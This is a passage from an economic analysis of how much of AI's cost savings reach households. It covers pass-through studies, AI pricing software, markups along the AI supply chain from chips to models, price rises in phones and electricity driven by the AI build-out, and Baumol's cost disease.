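Savings on fixed costs can still reach customers if they attract new firms. In Cournot's model, a firm's profit before fixed costs is (P − c)²/b, and new firms enter until that profit just covers the fixed cost. The gap between price and marginal cost is then proportional to the square root of the fixed cost. Suppose the $15 gap in the example just covers fixed costs, and AI cuts those costs by a fifth, or $3 a unit. Entry then narrows the gap to $13.42. Customers gain $1.58 of the $3, and the rest pays the additional firms' fixed costs. This could take years, and it won't happen where a licence, a patent or a large store of data keeps new firms out.

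### What happened after earlier cost cuts

Trade reforms in the 1990s made imported materials and parts much cheaper for Indian manufacturers. In *Prices, Markups, and Trade Reform*, De Loecker, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) studied how the manufacturers' prices responded. They estimated each product's markup from production data and divided the price by the markup to get marginal cost. When marginal cost fell by 10%, the price fell by only about 3% to 4%, because firms raised their markups. The researchers concluded that producers had gained relative to consumers, at least in the years immediately after the reforms.

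In the $100 example, the $10 saving cuts marginal cost by 11.8%. At the Indian rate of pass-through, the price would fall by roughly $4.

Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2019), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices*, separately estimated how Belgian manufacturers' prices responded to their own costs and to their competitors' prices. A typical firm cut its price by about 6% when its own costs fell by 10%, and by about 4% when its competitors cut their prices by 10%. Small firms passed on their cost changes in full and did not respond to competitors' prices. Large firms cut their prices by around 5% in each case.

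These estimates imply that if only one Belgian firm saved $10, it would cut its price by about $7. If all its competitors saved the same amount, each price cut would prompt others until the price had fallen by the same percentage as cost, 11.8%, or slightly more than $10. As in Cournot's model, customers gain much more when all firms make the saving. But the saving was also widespread among Indian manufacturers, and they still kept most of it, so firms may not pass on the full saving, especially in the first few years.

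Factory automation is more similar to AI than a tariff is. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) studied French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015 in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* To separate cause from effect, they used changes at foreign suppliers of industrial equipment that made automation more attractive to some French firms than to others. A 10% increase in automation lowered consumer prices by about 0.5% and raised sales by 3.7% and profits by 7.8%, so customers and owners both gained. These figures do not show what share of the savings firms passed on, because they relate prices to the amount of automation, not to the money it saved.

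### Five comparisons of AI use and prices

The two American studies of AI and actual prices reach opposite results. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found slower price growth in industries that use AI more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) found faster price growth in sectors whose work is more exposed to AI. In Europe, Jakub Borowski, Jarko Fidrmuc and Krystian Jaworski linked AI use to lower inflation, according to *AI and Inflation*, a summary for investors by Swedroe (2026).

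Surveys of firms' expectations for their own prices also conflict. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank (ECB) study by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that the heaviest users of AI expect larger price rises than non-users. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, a Bank of Italy study by Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), found that Italian adopters expect smaller rises than non-adopters.

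| Study | Measure of AI | Prices | Result where AI use or exposure is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highfill and Samuels | Top quarter of 61 US industries by reported use | Industry output prices, 2022–23 | Growth 2.3 points a year lower |
| Abo-Zaid | Share of analytical and information tasks in a sector's work | US producer prices after late 2022 | Inflation 0.75 to 1 point higher |
| Borowski and colleagues, reported by Swedroe | Share of firms using AI in 2024, by sector, in 24 EU countries | Producer prices | Inflation 0.3 to 0.6 points lower for each 10 points of adoption |
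| Ferrando and colleagues | Firms' own description of how much they use | Own prices over the next year, asked in December 2025 | 0.85 points higher for significant users only |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Firms that say they have adopted AI | Own expected prices, asked in late 2024 | Smaller increases |

#### The Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison

The main result follows from the averages that Highfill and Samuels report. Before 2022, prices grew 1.2% a year in the AI-intensive industries and 2.2% in the others. In 2022 and 2023, they grew 2.3% a year in the AI-intensive industries and 5.6% in the others. The gap therefore widened by 2.3 percentage points, from 1.0 to 3.3.

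They also use the accounting identity for productivity gains to break down price growth. Wages added 1.1 points less to price growth in the AI-intensive group than in other industries, and materials added 0.2 points less. Payments to capital, which include profit, added 1.0 point more, though that estimate is imprecise. Together the inputs explain about 0.2 points of the gap in price growth, and faster TFP growth explains the other 2.1. If AI had caused all of this, buyers would have received about the whole productivity gain, and some income would have moved from workers to owners.

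There is good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the productivity difference. The averages imply that TFP in the less AI-intensive industries went from growing about 0.5% a year to shrinking about 0.4%. That decline accounts for about two-fifths of the difference, and AI can hardly explain a decline in the industries that used it less.

The gap is also far too large for AI's productivity gains to explain. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. Even if all of that gain had occurred in a quarter of industries and they had passed it on to customers in full, it would have lowered those industries' price growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year. The period the executives described was also mostly after 2022–23, and AI use was more common by then.

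Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference. They had only 22 observations of AI-intensive industries after 2021 (11 industries over two years). Their result hardly changed when they selected the industries that used AI most in 2018. That makes the result more robust, but it could also mean that those industries differ from others in some lasting way that has little to do with recent AI.

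#### How the 2022 price shock could affect both American results

Energy and material prices soared in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and while many supply chains were still recovering from the pandemic. Before then, energy and materials cost the AI-intensive industries about 6% of their revenue, compared with 28% in the others. The higher costs directly explain little of the price gap, since materials account for only 0.2 points of it and energy for almost nothing. But shortages and shifts in what people bought could also have reduced productivity in industries that make physical goods.

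Abo-Zaid starts the comparison in late 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT. By then the surge in goods prices was ending, but services prices were still rising quickly as wages caught up. Sectors with a lot of analytical office work would therefore have had relatively high inflation then even without AI. Much the same industries can appear to have relatively low inflation if the comparison begins before the surge and relatively high inflation if it begins near the peak.

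The studies also rank industries differently. Highfill and Samuels use how many firms report using AI, whereas Abo-Zaid uses how much of an industry's work AI might be able to do. A law firm that has never bought an AI tool would count as highly exposed under Abo-Zaid's measure.

Abo-Zaid argues that adopting AI has raised costs so far, because firms must pay for computing, software and reorganisation before they see the savings. This is plausible for some firms, but it would explain the full result only if exposed sectors had added costs worth 0.75% to 1% of their revenue every year and passed all of them on. The paper also relates economy-wide inflation to an index of AI patents, investment and data centres, and attributes about 0.2 percentage points of annual inflation between 2007 and 2025 to AI. That estimate includes the extra demand from building data centres, so it doesn't measure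 how firms that use AI price their products.

#### The European results

In the EU comparison, the share of firms using AI in 2024 ranged from under 5% in some Eastern European service sectors to over 40% in advanced manufacturing in Western and Northern Europe. Across that range, the estimate implies that producer inflation was 1 to 2 percentage points lower where AI use was highest than where it was lowest. But Eastern European countries also had higher inflation after the pandemic for other reasons, including energy costs and fast wage growth, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the effect of AI from other differences between countries.

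Swedroe reports that the link was stronger in services and absent where few firms used AI. He interprets this as a threshold that firms must cross before they benefit from AI. Another possible reason, based on Cournot's model, is that a few adopters in a large market lower the price too little to detect.

The ECB survey covers about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. About 70% used AI to some extent, but only the 7% that described their use as significant expected to raise prices more than non-users. These firms didn't expect their wages or other input costs to grow more slowly, so they may have had no saving to pass on. They were also 17 percentage points more likely than non-users to expect higher sales in the next three months, and firms with strong demand tend to raise prices with or without AI. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that better products could be part of the explanation. If so, customers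 might be getting more for their money even at a higher price.

The Italian results look more like firms sharing savings with their customers. Between 2016–22 and 2023–24, return on assets rose by about 0.55 percentage points more at adopters than at firms that considered AI irrelevant to their business. Adopters also planned smaller price increases. But the comparison firms may differ from adopters in many other ways. The survey question also gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some adopters may not have used anything like a chatbot or a predictive model.

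None of the five comparisons follows the cost and price of the same product before and after a firm adopts AI. Researchers would also need to study firms that adopted AI for reasons unrelated to demand, as in the French automation study. Highfill and Samuels call for data on what each industry spends on AI, adjusted for quality. Until such evidence exists, the studies of tariffs and factory automation are a better guide to pass-through than the studies of AI.

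### Software that sets prices

AI can also change how a firm sets prices, apart from any effect on its costs. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) lists pricing behaviour and cost pass-through among the ways AI could alter inflation.

A firm's markup can rise even as its price falls. If a monopoly with straight-line demand saves $10 per unit and passes on $5 by cutting its price from $100 to $95, its markup rises from 1.18 to 1.27. Pricing software is more worrying for customers because it can raise the markup even when costs have not fallen, which means a higher price.

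*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used US job advertisements to find firms that were building AI pricing software. It counted advertisements that asked for AI skills and mentioned pricing. These made up 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 and 1.61% in 2022, then fell to 1.34% in early 2024. The method misses firms that buy the software instead of building it.

Between 2010 and 2023, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's pricing jobs that were AI jobs was associated with an extra 0.26% growth in its markup and an extra 1.1% growth in its sales. If costs stayed the same, that markup increase would add about 26 cents to a $100 price. The link with markups was much stronger at medium-sized firms, at 1.2%, and not statistically detectable at small and large ones.

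Adams and colleagues explain this with a model of a firm that doesn't know exactly what its customers are willing to pay. AI helps the firm find out, so it can set prices closer to the most profitable level. The firm might then charge some customers less, if it discovers that its earlier prices were too high to win their business.

The correlation could also have other causes. A firm with growing power over its customers has more reason to hire pricing experts. The researchers also measured markups as sales divided by the cost of goods sold, so a firm that cut its production costs without changing its prices would appear to have raised its markup.

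Pricing programs might also learn to avoid competing with each other. Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, simulated two identical sellers whose programs learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. When both sellers' costs fell from $1.00 to $0.70 in the model's units, one seller passed on 56% of the saving and the other 44%. Under all 16 sets of conditions Tadigotla tried, customers were worse off than if each seller had chosen its best price given the other's.

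This is weak evidence about real firms. The sellers were identical, so the difference between 56% and 44% indicates how noisy the results are. Their programs could change prices only in steps of 15 cents, half the size of the saving, and there is no evidence that the programs had finished learning. Tadigotla does not claim to have found collusion, or that any real company sets prices this way.

### Whether AI helps large firms or their rivals

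AI could raise markups by helping large firms grow at the expense of small ones. Firooz and colleagues compared US industries using listed companies' sales and the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest company's share of sales grew by about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI hiring grew one standard deviation faster. That relationship disappeared between 2019 and 2025. In both periods, however, markups grew 4% to 5% more in the industries with faster growth in AI hiring.

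Their model offers an explanation. Adopting AI has fixed costs, such as retraining staff and reorganising work, so only the most productive firms adopt it at first. These firms are also the largest and charge the highest markups. As AI spreads, existing users produce more cheaply and take business from other firms, while smaller firms start to adopt it and win some of that business back.

In Firooz and colleagues' model, the largest firms' share of sales rises until about 15% of firms use AI, and then falls. They conclude that US industries should become less concentrated from here, because adoption has already reached about 18%. This prediction depends on a narrow margin, since the model fitted to US data produces an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the turning point. If the executives' figure of 69% is more accurate, adoption is already well past that point.

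How the average markup changes depends on why AI spreads. If AI itself becomes cheaper or better, the average markup keeps rising, because the large firms that already use AI save the most and keep part of the saving. If the fixed cost of adoption falls, existing users save nothing directly, but adoption spreads to smaller firms with lower markups. As these firms gain customers, the average markup peaks and starts to fall. Since markups have continued to rise with AI hiring, Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper and better AI has been the main cause so far.

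They also find that a subsidy of about 3% of AI users' revenue would raise welfare by the equivalent of 0.35% of consumption, even though it increases the average markup. Firms with market power produce too little, and the subsidy makes them produce more. But the model has a single household that receives all the profits, so it cannot show whether people who own no shares would benefit.

Customers would probably gain more from making AI easier for small firms to adopt than from making it cheaper for firms that already use it. In the model, easier adoption eventually lowers the average markup. It also lets more of an industry's firms cut their costs, which in a market of ten firms increases the price cut from 91 cents to about $9.

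## How much the suppliers of AI keep

The price cuts of up to $9 in the $100 example depend on the AI supplier charging only $2 a unit. If it charged $8, the firm would save $4 per unit instead of $10, and customers would get a smaller price cut however many competitors the firm had. The table uses the same straight-line demand as before and assumes that every firm in the market adopts AI.

| AI fee per unit | Saving after the fee | Price cut, one firm | Price cut, three firms | Price cut, ten firms |
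|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10 | $5.00 | $7.50 | $9.09 |
| $8 | $4 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.64 |
| $11 | $1 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.91 |

The firm uses $12 less labour per unit in every row, so expensive AI displaces as much work as cheap AI. The supplier could charge almost $12 per unit, because the firm gains whenever the fee is lower than the wages it saves.

### How markups build up along the supply chain

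Several companies share the fee that firms pay to use AI. Chip companies, led by NVIDIA, sell processors to cloud companies, which install them in data centres and rent out computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that power to train and run their models. They charge firms to use the models, often by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

Each company's price is the next company's cost, so a markup early in the chain gets marked up again later. The table shows how an $8 fee could arise.

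| Stage | Own costs | Paid to the previous stage | Markup | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $0.50 | – | 4.0 | $2.00 |
| Cloud computing | $0.50 | $2.00 | 1.6 | $4.00 |
| Model | – | $4.00 | 2.0 | $8.00 |

The markups on chips and models are close to recent figures for NVIDIA and Anthropic, while the cloud markup is only an illustration. Running the AI takes $1 of resources, and the other $7 goes to the three suppliers. Some of the $7 isn't profit, since the model developer also has to pay its researchers and train the next model.

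If the chip company sold at cost, it would give up $1.50. With the other two markups unchanged, the final fee would fall by $4.80, to $3.20. If all three markups were about 1.3, the fee would be roughly $2.

A company that owned two neighbouring stages of the supply chain would have a reason to drop the markup between them, because that markup reduces its own sales. But it could also favour its own products or refuse to supply rivals.

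### When the supplier's profits leave the country

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models AI as an imported input and finds that a whole country can end up worse off if the foreign supplier sets a high price.

A firm deciding whether to adopt AI compares the fee with the wages it saves. The country gains if what the displaced workers produce in their next jobs is worth more than the part of the fee that goes abroad. The table applies this to the $100 example, assuming the firm's output stays the same.

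| What the displaced workers produce elsewhere | National gain, $2 fee paid abroad | National gain, $8 fee paid abroad | National gain, $8 fee paid at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $10 | $4 | $11 |
| $6 | $4 | −$2 | $5 |
| $0 | −$2 | −$8 | −$1 |

If the displaced workers produce $6 elsewhere, paying an $8 fee to a foreign supplier makes the country $2 poorer. The firm still adopts the AI because it saves $4. When the supplier is domestic, the fee only moves money within the country, and the national cost is the $1 of resources used to run the AI.

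Athey and Scott Morton expect displaced workers to crowd into services that AI affects less, such as care, where each extra worker adds less and pay falls. If the AI supplier then raises its fee, these workers can lose a second time, which the paper calls "double harm". Products made with AI become more expensive, but the old jobs don't return, because a firm that has automated a task won't rehire people because of a slightly higher fee.

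In Jackson and Kanik's model, by contrast, expensive AI protects workers whom AI can replace, because firms use less AI and employ more people. Athey and Scott Morton assume that each firm automates the work either completely or not at all, so a higher fee brings jobs back only if it makes firms abandon AI altogether. Displaced workers can still gain from a higher fee in some cases, such as when their new jobs need a fairly fixed mix of skilled and unskilled people, because the fee also pushes skilled workers into those jobs.

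A supplier can charge for each use or charge each firm a fixed sum for access. A usage fee raises the firm's marginal cost. An access fee raises its fixed costs, so fewer firms can cover them, and customers have fewer products to choose from. In the model, firms adopt AI as long as:

(marginal cost with AI / marginal cost without AI)^(η − 1) ≤ F / (F + A)

Here F is a firm's other fixed costs, A is the access fee, and η measures how readily customers switch between products. In the $100 example, marginal cost is $85 without AI and $73 plus the usage fee with it. With no access fee, the supplier can charge at most $12 per unit. If η is 6, which gives a markup of 1.2, and a regulator caps the usage fee at $2, the supplier can still charge an access fee equal to 87% of the firm's other fixed costs. If total spending stayed the same, almost half the firms would have to close. Athey and Scott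 Morton therefore argue that capping only one of the two fees may achieve little.

The most a supplier can charge also falls as AI spreads. If wages for the displaced work dropped by a quarter, a firm without AI could get the $12 of work done for $9, so the usage fee could not exceed $9.

All of this is theory, and Athey and Scott Morton do not estimate the size of the losses. Their assumption that AI is imported fits most countries better than the United States, where many leading suppliers are based. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that it can still be a useful approximation where profits stay in the country but few people share in them. They also acknowledge that limiting suppliers' profits too severely could weaken the incentive to build better AI.

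### How much competition there is at each stage

Competition looks strongest among model developers and weakest among chip companies. The table combines recent company accounts with figures from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief.

| Stage | Number or size of suppliers | Recent operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA had 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs) in 2023 | NVIDIA: 67% |
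| Cloud computing | The three largest companies had 74% of the market in 2023 | – |
| Models | 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 | Anthropic: 11%, adjusted |

#### Chips and cloud computing

NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it sold its products for about four times what they cost to produce. Research and other operating expenses were $9.2 billion, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion. The reward for developing new chips is therefore far larger than NVIDIA's current spending on development, although investors also took risks in earlier years.

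Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's data-centre products in that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They are big enough to bargain, but so far this has not lowered NVIDIA's margin.

New cloud companies face high building costs, and customers find it hard to move their data and software to another provider. The OECD also warns that companies active at several stages of the AI supply chain could bundle AI with their existing products or give only selected customers access to the best models.

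#### Models

The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers with a model in that leading group rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. After allowing for quality, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving every year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put further downward pressure on prices. In the supply-chain example, a firm that could do the job with an open model might rent the computing power for $4 instead of paying $8. It would avoid the model developer's markup but still pay the markups on chips and cloud computing.

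The 80% fall in prices overstates how much cheaper AI has become for many firms, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than a simple chatbot. If an agent needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before, even after an 80% price cut, though the agent may do a much better job. Prices can also fall without reducing suppliers' profits, because suppliers' costs are falling too.

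Anthropic's accounts show high markups but modest profits. It received less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.07 in the second quarter of 2026, when it received $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The improvement probably came partly from spreading the cost of reserved capacity over many more sales. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That margin probably leaves out pay in shares, a real cost to the owners, as the adjusted figures for the first half of the year do.

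Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it must pay about 70% of that whether or not it needs the capacity. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic would have good reason to cut prices to fill its unused capacity, which would benefit customers at the expense of investors.

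### What households already pay for the build-out

Households that never use AI are paying more for some products because AI companies need the same chips, electricity and builders. Goldman Sachs estimates that this added 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the year to May 2026, but only 0.1 points to inflation in the core consumer price index, which weights purchases differently (Lichtenberg, *Goldman*, 2026). For a household that spends $50,000 a year on goods and services other than food and energy, the two estimates amount to $150 and $50.

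#### Phones and computers

Goldman's analysts expected the average price of computers and non-Apple smartphones to rise about 10% in 2026. In a newer forecast, the market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price worldwide to rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC also expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027.

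The main cause is a shortage of memory chips, since AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the available capacity. The shortage is already affecting sales. Phone shipments were 22% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

Part of the rise in the average phone price comes from fewer cheap phones being sold, as GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains. Phones under $200 made up about 42% of shipments in 2025, and IDC's forecast implies 19% in 2027. If these phones cost $150 on average and no phone changed in price, the change in mix alone would raise the average from about $455 to $576, roughly half of the increase IDC expects.

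This makes the like-for-like price rise smaller than the headline figure. But someone who wanted a $150 phone and can now find only a $250 one still pays $100 more. These buyers are likely to have lower incomes, so the shortage probably hurts poorer households most.

#### Electricity

US consumer electricity prices were 4.6% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of data centres. That increase adds about $7 to a $150 monthly bill. Goldman expects electricity costs to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years.

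Construction workers have gained from the same boom. Their wages rose 4.3% over the year, compared with 3.5% for all workers, according to Axios' *The messy interplay between AI, productivity and inflation*. The article also quotes David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, who in April thought most companies were unlikely to have made large savings from the newest models, let alone passed them on.

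#### Software subscriptions

Several software companies raised their prices as they added AI features. Microsoft charged 30% more for a personal Microsoft 365 subscription from January 2025. Adobe raised the price of its photography plan by 50% soon afterwards, and Intuit raised that of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% in August 2025.

Goldman points out that official inflation figures count these price increases in full, without adjusting for the new features. The figures therefore overstate inflation for people who value the features, while people who never use them pay more for no benefit.

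### Temporary scarcity and lasting market power

High prices caused by a shortage should fall once producers add capacity, so a shortage delays households' gains from AI. If a supplier has lasting market power, its markup stays high even when supply is ample, which can permanently reduce the share of the gains that reaches households.

High memory prices seem to come mostly from a shortage, though a long one. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, because producers will probably send new capacity to AI servers first. It also forecasts that PC sales would not rebound even if AI demand fell (Hunt 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). Electricity prices may also stay high after supply catches up, because utilities typically recover the cost of new power lines from customers over decades.

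Software is closer to a case of market power, because sellers can supply another copy at almost no cost and many customers find it hard to leave a program that holds their files. But AI features use computing power, so some of the price increases may reflect higher costs.

NVIDIA's profits probably come both from shortages, because chip production is slow to expand, and from customers having built their software around its products, which makes it hard for rivals to win them over. NVIDIA doubled its revenue over the past year while its gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points, so the extra supply has not yet reduced its markup. It expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, and would still sell its products for about three and a half times their production cost. The decline could come from either the cost of launching its newest chips or competition.

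### How to tell whether the suppliers' share is changing

The most direct measure would be the AI fee as a share of the costs that AI saves. In the $100 example, the share is 17% with a $2 fee and 67% with an $8 fee. This share can't be calculated from national accounts because they don't record AI as a separate input. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and the price of renting that capital.

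That share could rise or fall as rental prices fall. By their formula, if AI becomes 80% cheaper relative to wages, its income relative to labour's falls by 55% when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1.5, this ratio more than doubles because firms use so much more AI. Suppliers could therefore receive a growing share of income even in a competitive market with thin profits.

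Assessing suppliers' market power requires comparing their prices with their costs. In a competitive market, the rental price of AI falls as fast as the cost of producing the equipment and models behind it. If costs fall faster than prices for several years, suppliers are keeping more of the gain.

| What to watch | Suppliers keep more if | Suppliers keep less if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a finished task, compared with the labour it saves | The fee falls more slowly than suppliers' costs | The fee falls as fast as suppliers' costs, or faster |
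| NVIDIA's gross margin, now 74.8% | It stays near 75% after chips become plentiful | It falls as rival chips win customers |
| Model developers' operating margins | They rise well above Anthropic's 11% and stay there | They stay low as sales grow |
| Time a model spends in the leading group, now a few months | Leaders stay ahead for years | New developers keep overtaking them |
| Open-weight models | They fall too far behind to replace paid models | They can do most business tasks |

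These measures can also move in different directions. If model developers compete away their profits while NVIDIA keeps its margin, firms that use AI will pay less, but a larger share of what they pay will go to NVIDIA's owners.

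## Cost disease and the household budget

Even if AI suppliers kept almost none of the gains and firms using AI passed on every saving, households would benefit from lower prices only on the things AI makes cheaper. Much of a typical budget goes on rent, health care and other services that take about as many hours of work as they did a generation ago. The prices of these services tend to rise faster than other prices, partly because of changes in other industries.

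### Why services get dearer when factories improve

The explanation comes from the economist William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which distinguishes work where labour is only a means to the product from work where the labour is itself the product. Manufacturing is the first type. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into it, so manufacturers can cut the hours year after year. Teaching and live music are the second type. Parents judge a school partly by its class sizes, and a half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour each, however much technology improves elsewhere.

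Factories and schools hire from the same labour market. Suppose productivity and pay in factories both rise 2% a year, so the labour cost of an air conditioner stays the same. A school has to raise pay by about 2% as well, or its teachers will eventually leave. If each teacher teaches the same number of pupils as before, the labour cost per pupil also rises 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. Economists call this cost disease.

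In Baumol's notation, a is output per hour in the service, b is output per hour in the factory at the start, r is the yearly growth of factory productivity and t is the number of years. If both sectors pay the same wage, then:

cost of the service / cost of the factory good = (b / a) × e^(rt)

The wage cancels out, so the ratio rises at the rate r regardless of how dollar wages change. If wages stayed the same, the school's costs would be flat and air conditioners would get 2% cheaper every year.

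Cost disease makes care more expensive by raising carers' pay, so it is also a way for productivity gains to reach households through wages. If the rules allow one nursery worker for every four infants and she earns $20 an hour, her wages cost each family $5 an hour. If competition from other employers pushes her pay up to $30, each family pays $7.50. Parents whose own pay has also risen by half work no longer than before to pay for an hour of care, but parents whose pay hasn't risen are worse off.

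AI could also make care cheaper if displaced workers crowd into care jobs and push down pay, as Athey and Scott Morton expect. In a poll of economists about cost disease, Nordhaus similarly commented that it "could go either way depending upon labor demand", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*. Flat nursery fees during an AI boom could therefore be a sign of weak wages.

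### Two workers and two products

A small example shows how much a slow sector can hold back the gain. One worker makes one unit of product A a day, another makes one unit of product B, and households always want equal amounts of both.

AI then doubles how much of A a worker can make. If both workers stayed where they were, there would be two units of A for every unit of B, and the second unit of A would be useless. So a third of the first worker's time moves to B. The economy now makes 1.33 units of each, and consumption has risen by a third. If productivity in A becomes m times its original level, households consume this much of each product:

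2m / (1 + m)

| Productivity in A | Units of each product consumed | Price of B relative to A | Share of work and spending that goes to B | Extra consumption from a further 1% productivity gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 67% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10 | 91% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 100 | 99% | 0.01% |

A tenfold improvement in A's productivity raises consumption by 82%. Even if A needed no labour, consumption could only double, because both workers would then be making B. Baumol reached the same result for a whole economy. If people keep consuming the two sectors' outputs in the same proportion, nearly all workers end up in the sector with slower productivity growth, and the economy's growth falls towards zero.

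But households can usually replace some of B with A, which changes the result considerably. The next table repeats the example for different elasticities of substitution between the two products. The gain is the rise in income that would have been worth as much to households if prices had stayed at their original levels.

| Elasticity between A and B | Gain if A doubles | Gain if A rises tenfold | Largest possible gain | Share of spending on B after a tenfold rise |
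|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 131% | 300% | 76% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 450% | No limit | 9% |

The limit on the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 is higher than in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula because workers here can move from making A to making B. Once the elasticity reaches 1, B no longer limits the gain.

New products can also raise the elasticity. Live music was one of Baumol's examples of slow productivity growth, but he acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for it and achieved spectacular productivity gains. A recording lets millions of people hear the quintet, even though the musicians take as long as ever to play it. Companies have a strong incentive to develop AI that does something similar for medical advice or tuition, because both are now expensive.

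When a service becomes expensive and people can do without it, they may buy less of it. Baumol's examples were fine restaurants, handmade furniture and large houses that need many servants. He expected some of these activities to become luxuries and others to be taken over by amateurs or depend on public money.

### How well the theory fits American prices

US industry data from 1948 to 2001 broadly fit the cost disease pattern. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006; journal version 2008) found that industries with slow technical progress had clearly rising relative prices and falling relative output. The growing weight of these industries also tended to reduce productivity growth across the economy.

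In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2019) tracked the inflation-adjusted prices of particular goods and services from 1950 to 2016.

| Good or service | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Higher education | 586 |
| Schools | 534 |
| Health care; legal and other professional services | More than 300 |
| Car repair | 175 |
| New cars | About 50 |
| Home appliances | About 14 |

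Factories build cars with less and less labour, but mechanics still repair them one at a time. The real price of a new car halved while the price of repairs rose by three-quarters.

Helland and Tabarrok concluded that cost disease explains most of the rise in education and health care costs, because both depend on skilled workers whose pay has risen. They rejected better quality as the main cause. Real spending per pupil in public schools rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, but the maths scores of 17-year-olds have not improved comparably since the late 1970s.

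That increase is more than fivefold, which seems too large for higher pay alone to explain. If staff pay had tripled in real terms, schools would also have needed about 80% more staff time per pupil to reach the 2013 figure. Cost disease explains why the same number of teachers costs more, but not why schools choose to hire more teachers per pupil.

Tuition at public colleges has also risen because students pay a larger share of the costs. According to Helland and Tabarrok, that share grew from about 50% in 2000 to nearly 75% in 2015. This shift would raise a student's bill by almost half even if teaching cost no more than before.

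Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* disputes much of the analysis, and in the same debate Econlib suggests that prices have risen most where government pays a large or growing share. Education and health care both fit that description. But rising prices could be the cause rather than the result, since voters may want government to pay more as a service gets more expensive. The blog Slate Star Codex doubts that doctors' pay has risen enough to fit the theory. It found median pay of $260,000 in 1973 and $225,000 in 1982 after adjusting for inflation, and recent averages between $209,000 and $299,000. These figures come from different surveys, and doctors are only part of the health workforce, but they fit poorly with an explanation based on rising pay.

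Comparisons between countries suggest that cost disease explains only part of America's high health spending. *The Transformative Potential for Price Transparency in Healthcare* (2019) reports that the United States spent 17.8% of GDP on health, compared with an average of 11.5% in ten similar countries. Cost disease affects those countries too, since their doctors and nurses also treat patients one at a time and their employers also compete for staff. The article attributes the difference mainly to higher American prices and administrative costs. The difference is about a third of US health spending, and it is the part that AI and better rules have the best chance of reducing.

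### Where household money goes

A Bureau of Labor Statistics report by Meyers, Paulin and Thiel shows how spending changed in 2024 for each fifth of US households, ranked by income. Its figures, combined with the totals in the bureau's *Consumer Expenditures* (2025), imply the approximate budget shares below.

| | Lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $35,046 | $66,900 | $150,342 |
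| Housing, including utilities and furniture | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Health care | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Education | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Restaurants and takeaways | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Personal care | 1% | 1% | 1% |
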